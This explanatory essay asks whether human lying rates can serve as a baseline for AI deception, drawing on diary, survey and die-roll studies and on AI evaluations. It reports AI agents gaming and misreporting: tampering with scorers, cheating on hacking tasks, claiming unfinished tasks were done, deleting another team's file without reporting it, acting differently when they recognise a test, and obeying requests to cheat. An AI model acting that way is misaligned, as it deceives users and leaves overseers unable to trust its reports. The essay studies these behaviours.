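This kind of scoring needs more data than most studies collect. In HealthBench, 94% of items had exactly two graders, so when they disagreed, there was no way to tell whether most doctors would have favored one side.

A cheaper option is to have three or more experts answer each case and report results separately for cases where they agreed and cases where they disagreed. A model that contradicts a unanimous panel has probably made a mistake, but one that gives the same answer as two doctors out of five may have given good advice.

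## Whether human lying rates can serve as a baseline for deception

Agreeing on a diagnosis is hard even when everyone is trying to get it right. Comparing the honesty of people and models also requires telling lies from mistakes. Deception means causing or trying to cause a false belief, and a model can invent a court case without trying to mislead anyone.

For decades, researchers have measured how often people lie. A defender of language models could therefore argue, as others do about misdiagnoses, that a model is acceptable if it deceives people less often than a person would.

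### Lies in diaries and surveys

In *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) asked 77 college students and 70 members of the local community to keep a diary of their social interactions for a week and note every time they intentionally tried to mislead someone. The students reported 1.96 lies a day and the community members 0.97. The students lied in about one in three interactions and the community members in one in five. Most participants didn't regard their lies as serious.

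The standard deviation among the community members was 0.98 lies a day. If they had all been equally inclined to lie, chance alone would have given their weekly averages a standard deviation of about √(0.97 / 7), or 0.37, so some people must have lied much more than others.

Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 US adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but 60% said they had told none, and 5% told almost half of all the lies. That means about 50 people averaged roughly 16 lies each, while the other 350 who lied averaged two or three.

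A survey of one day can't distinguish a habitual liar from someone who lied unusually often that day. Levine later worked on a study that followed people over time. HealthDay's *Liar Liar Chronic Fibbers Are Rare Study Reveals* (2021) reports that he described a top 1% who tell more than 15 lies a day, "day in, day out".

All these figures depend on people admitting their lies. Serota and Levine (2014) cite a study in which self-reported lying correlated with other measures of lying. This is good evidence that people who report more lies tell more lies, but it doesn't show that the totals are right, since the correlation would be the same if everybody reported only half their lies.

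### Lying about dice and coins

Economists measure lying without relying on confessions by letting people lie in private for money. In the usual experiment, a participant rolls a die that nobody else can see, reports the number and receives that amount. The researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but a large group of honest people would report an average of about 3.5.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for truth-telling*, combined 90 papers on experiments of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. With a six-sided die, this corresponds to an average report of

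*3.5 + 0.25 × (6 − 3.5) = 4.1*

Very different amounts of lying could produce this average. If a quarter of the participants always reported a six, about 21% of the reports would be false, because some of those participants would really have rolled a six. If three-quarters of the people who rolled less than a six added one to their number, 63% of all reports would be false.

A coin toss is easier to interpret because there is only one way to lie. Suppose 100 people each toss a coin and are paid if they report heads, and 60 report heads. About 10 of the 50 who tossed tails must have lied, or 20% of those who had something to gain. Dividing by all 100 participants gives a lying rate of 10%.

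In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig combined 565 experiments that used dice, coins, puzzles for which people reported their own scores, or a game in which one player sends another a true or false message. The measured dishonesty depended partly on the task, and laboratory studies found more of it than field studies. Hertwig concluded that estimating how likely people are to be dishonest requires considering the situation and the temptation, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*. Fraud allegations and retractions in dishonesty research are another reason not to rely on any single experiment.

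### Dishonesty among professionals

Surveys of professionals usually ask whether they have lied at work, either ever or in the past year. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Daniele Fanelli, 2009) pooled surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted that they had fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. When asked about colleagues, about 14% said they knew of someone who had falsified data. As an estimate of how many scientists do this, the first figure is probably too low because people don't like to confess, and the second may be too high because several people can report the same colleague.

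In a survey of 1,891 US physicians that Iezzoni and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in 2012, about 11% said they had told a patient or a child's guardian something untrue in the past year, and more than half said they had described a prognosis more positively than the facts warranted. The 11% figure is compatible with very different rates of untruths per visit. If every doctor has 2,000 patient visits a year and each of the 11% told one untruth that year, the overall rate is about one per 18,000 visits. If each of them told one every working week, it is about one per 360 visits.

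Professionals may be no more honest than other adults. Serota's research suggests that prolific liars tend to have higher occupational status, according to Oakland University. He defined prolific liars as people who tell more than two lies a day in the US or more than four in the UK. But these counts include lies told at home, so they don't show how honest a surgeon is with patients.

### How researchers measure deception by models

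One way to test a model for lying is to compare what it states under pressure with what it states when it has no reason to lie. The best-known test of this kind is MASK, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used on a range of models. A tester first asks neutral questions to find out what the model represents as true. The tester then writes a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something else, such as a role speaking for a company whose product has a fault.

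The test scores honesty and accuracy separately. A model that gives the same wrong answer with and without pressure is inaccurate but honest. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) uses a similar definition, under which a model is dishonest if pressure makes its answer diverge from its belief. If a model gives a different answer to the same neutral question 3% of the time, even without pressure, about 3% of its answers under pressure could look like lies, so testers need to ask the neutral question more than once.

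Another method is to give a model a task on which it could cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the tracker counts a model as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

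| Model | Share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). One scenario in 25 is 4%, so a score of about 4% could come from a model that cheats occasionally in every scenario or from one that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others.

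An agent can cheat or do damage without deceiving anyone. If it deletes another team's file, it has deceived someone only if it also hides or misreports what it did. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AISI, uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying any intention to deceive. Every model it analyzed attempted to cheat on some of the hacking tasks. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently acknowledge this, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

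The rate also depends on who looks for cheating and whether they report it as a share of passes or of attempts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Passes obtained by cheating therefore made up 37% of all passes and 15% of all attempts. Kouremetis notes that the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a well-known set of hacking tasks. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and aren't an absolute claim about any model.

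Developers occasionally publish deception rates from real use. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses were deceptive, down from 4.8% for o3. The figures came from a large set of conversations representative of normal ChatGPT use. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, for example by reporting that the model had finished a task when it hadn't.

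User complaints, like malpractice claims, can't provide such a rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving and classifies 3.4% of the reports as severe.

### Lies per day and lies per answer

An average of 1.65 lies a day can't be converted into a percentage of statements without knowing how many statements people make, which these surveys didn't measure. The share would be 1.65% for an adult who makes 100 statements a day and 0.165% for one who makes 1,000.

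OpenAI's rate is just as flexible. The table assumes that a typical GPT-5 response contains 20 statements, that a deceptive response contains one false statement, and that a conversation has ten responses whose chances of being deceptive are independent.

| Unit | People | GPT-5 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 1.65% or 0.165% | 0.105% |
| Responses | Unknown | 2.1% |
| Conversations | 20% | 19% |

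The 20% comes from the community members' diaries, and the other human figures come from the survey of 1,000 adults. GPT-5 looks more honest than people when lies are counted per statement and about as honest when they are counted per conversation. Because both figures are percentages, it is easy to compare the 2.1% of responses with the 0.165% of statements and wrongly conclude that the model lies 13 times as often as people do.

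Even if human and model rates used the same unit, they would count different kinds of lies. *Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games* (Capraro, 2018) distinguishes black lies, which benefit the liar at someone else's expense, from white lies, which benefit another person. Some white lies leave the liar worse off, and others benefit both people. A diary study counts a compliment about an ugly sweater the same as a lie to a business partner. OpenAI's definition would count a false report about a finished task but might not count the compliment.

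Intention is even harder to compare. Participants in a diary study know whether they meant to mislead someone. Researchers studying a model have to infer intention from a change in its answers or from its written reasoning, or else define deception without it. The incentives also differ, because a human participant can keep the money from a false report, while a model only receives text saying there will be a reward.

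### Tests that provoke deception

Many tests of models include some pressure or temptation. *DecepEval* (2026) compares nine leading models in 28 professional scenarios, each with a neutral version and one that gives the model a reason to deceive. Every model deceived more when it had a reason to. Some models that did well in the neutral version deceived much more in the other, enough to reverse the ranking.

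Pressure can increase deception by language models more than the offer of a reward does. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software development, the average rate of "active deception" across seven models was 50% in the neutral version, 56% when the prompt offered a reward and 68% under pressure.

Seeing other agents cheat can have an even larger effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. A developer could therefore quote the first rate and a critic the second for the same models.

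These results fit Hertwig's point about people. They also mean that a writer can make models look more or less deceptive than people by choosing which situations to compare. Models under pressure look much worse than adults describing an ordinary day, but they may look better than people if the comparison is between models on an ordinary day and people who can lie about a die roll for money.

Being watched changes behavior too. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people tell the truth mainly because they want to be honest and to be seen as honest. The second motive is stronger when someone can check. Models may behave differently if they recognize a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being evaluated. Gray Swan keeps its test items private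 so that they stay out of training data, but a model may still recognize an unfamiliar scenario as a test.

It's hard to know which side this favors. People filling in an anonymous survey have little to fear, while laboratory participants may suspect that someone can check the die. For models, the bias probably makes measured deception too low, at least in easily recognized tests.

### The same dishonest request to people and models

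The best direct comparison is *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people and models the same requests to cheat, which avoids many of these mismatches.

First, 390 participants wrote instructions for someone else to report a series of die rolls on their behalf, with more money for higher numbers. Another 975 participants then received these instructions, as did GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human recipients earned more if they followed the instructions. A second version replaced the dice with a tax return. Participants earned money from a sorting task and then had to declare it, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross.

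| Who | Rate |
|---|---|
| People reporting their own die rolls dishonestly | about 5% |
| People obeying a request to cheat as much as possible | about 25% to 40% |
| Models obeying such a request about taxes | about 60% |
| Models obeying such a request about die rolls | about 95% |

The 5% comes from related experiments in the same study. On the die rolls, Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of the requests to cheat fully, and the other three models obeyed 98%. Toulouse School of Economics' *What if using AI could make you more dishonest?* gives a range of 80% to 98% for the two tasks, which fits the die-roll results but leaves out the lower rate on the tax task.

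Köbis and colleagues also checked whether people had written clearer instructions for machines. When they swapped the instructions meant for models with those meant for people, the models still mostly obeyed and many of the people still refused.

About 15% of the participants who wrote instructions for the dice task wanted the agent to cheat fully. Out of 100 sets of instructions, human agents would therefore follow instructions to cheat fully in about four to six cases, and the models in about 12 to 15. This gap is smaller than the table suggests because most participants didn't ask the agent to lie.

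These participants were playing for small sums and had no professional license to lose. An accountant who could go to prison for a false tax return might refuse much more often, or might have more practice at finding a justification. The four models are also long out of date. They complied with dishonest requests much less often when the instructions forbade false reports, especially when the ban came at the end of the user's message, and newer models might need less prompting to refuse.

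The study also shows that a tool can make its user less honest, an effect that a test of the model alone would miss. In two earlier experiments, some participants delegated their reports to simpler software by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 15% of them chose full honesty, compared with 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves.

The result can reverse when nobody orders a lie. In *On humans and AI* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues, 2026), people and models played a finance chief deciding whether to stop a biased reporting policy. Investors already knew about the bias and corrected for it, so switching to unbiased figures could mislead them for a while. The models preferred truthful reporting more strongly than the people did, and the people also became more indecisive under pressure from management. This is weaker evidence about honesty than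 it seems, because a person who kept the old policy might have been trying to avoid misleading investors.

Economic games offer another way to compare people and models. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had nine models announce what they would do in a game and then choose. In a game where everyone benefits if at least one player volunteers to pay a cost, the models did not do what they had announced in roughly 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the number of players. People could play the same game, but researchers would have to decide whether a player who changes their mind after hearing the other announcements has lied.

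### A norm or an average

Someone choosing between a model and a professional has good reason to want a human lying rate. Suppose an insurance company needs summaries of claims, and some files contain facts that would force it to pay. If its qualified staff hide such a fact in 3% of files and a model does so in 1%, claimants are better off with the model, all else being equal. For the comparison to be fair, the staff must have a professional duty to be honest. They and the model must also work on the same files, under the same pressure to save money, so how often the staff lie to their friends is irrelevant.

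Critics can answer that honesty is a norm, and that nobody sets a norm by averaging what people do. A doctor caught falsifying records can't defend herself by showing that her colleagues typically do it more often. Likewise, a claimant whom the model deceived can complain that it should have been honest, and citing the 3% doesn't address that complaint.

The insurer can agree with all of this and still need the rate, because somebody has to summarize the files. If it rejected every model that ever deceived anyone, it would give the work to people who hide facts three times as often.

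A bigger problem for the insurer is comparing the model with the staff average. If 5% of the staff are responsible for half of the hidden facts, dismissing them would cut the rate from 3% to about 1.6%. Most of the staff might never hide anything. The model would then look good mainly because of a few people who shouldn't be doing the job, and the insurer could get most of the benefit of using the model by finding and dismissing them.

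Claimants can't choose who handles their file, so they face a 3% chance of getting a dishonest summary until the company finds the employees who lie. The average lying rate is the right baseline for claimants, while the typical employee's rate is the right one for a company that can identify its liars. A study that publishes the full distribution of lying rates across employees allows both comparisons.

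Averages across models can hide just as much variation. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested seven models on the same teamwork task. When their teammate stayed silent, 63% of the agents cheated, but two Claude models never did, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash always did. A buyer can avoid a dishonest model more easily than a patient can avoid a dishonest doctor, if someone has tested the model in a similar situation. If the tests miss the situation in which the model lies, it may tell many users the same lie.

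The norm for an assistant can also be stricter than the one for people. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to tell even white lies, such as pretending to like a disappointing gift. Most people would forgive a friend for such a lie, which affects one person who knows the friend and can guess when a compliment is only polite. But users who ask a model whether their business plan is good need to know that it would tell them if the plan were bad.

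A developer that adopts this norm can check whether its model follows the norm by counting the model's white lies, without knowing how often people tell them. The human rate becomes useful again when the model breaks the norm and a customer has to decide whether to use the model anyway.
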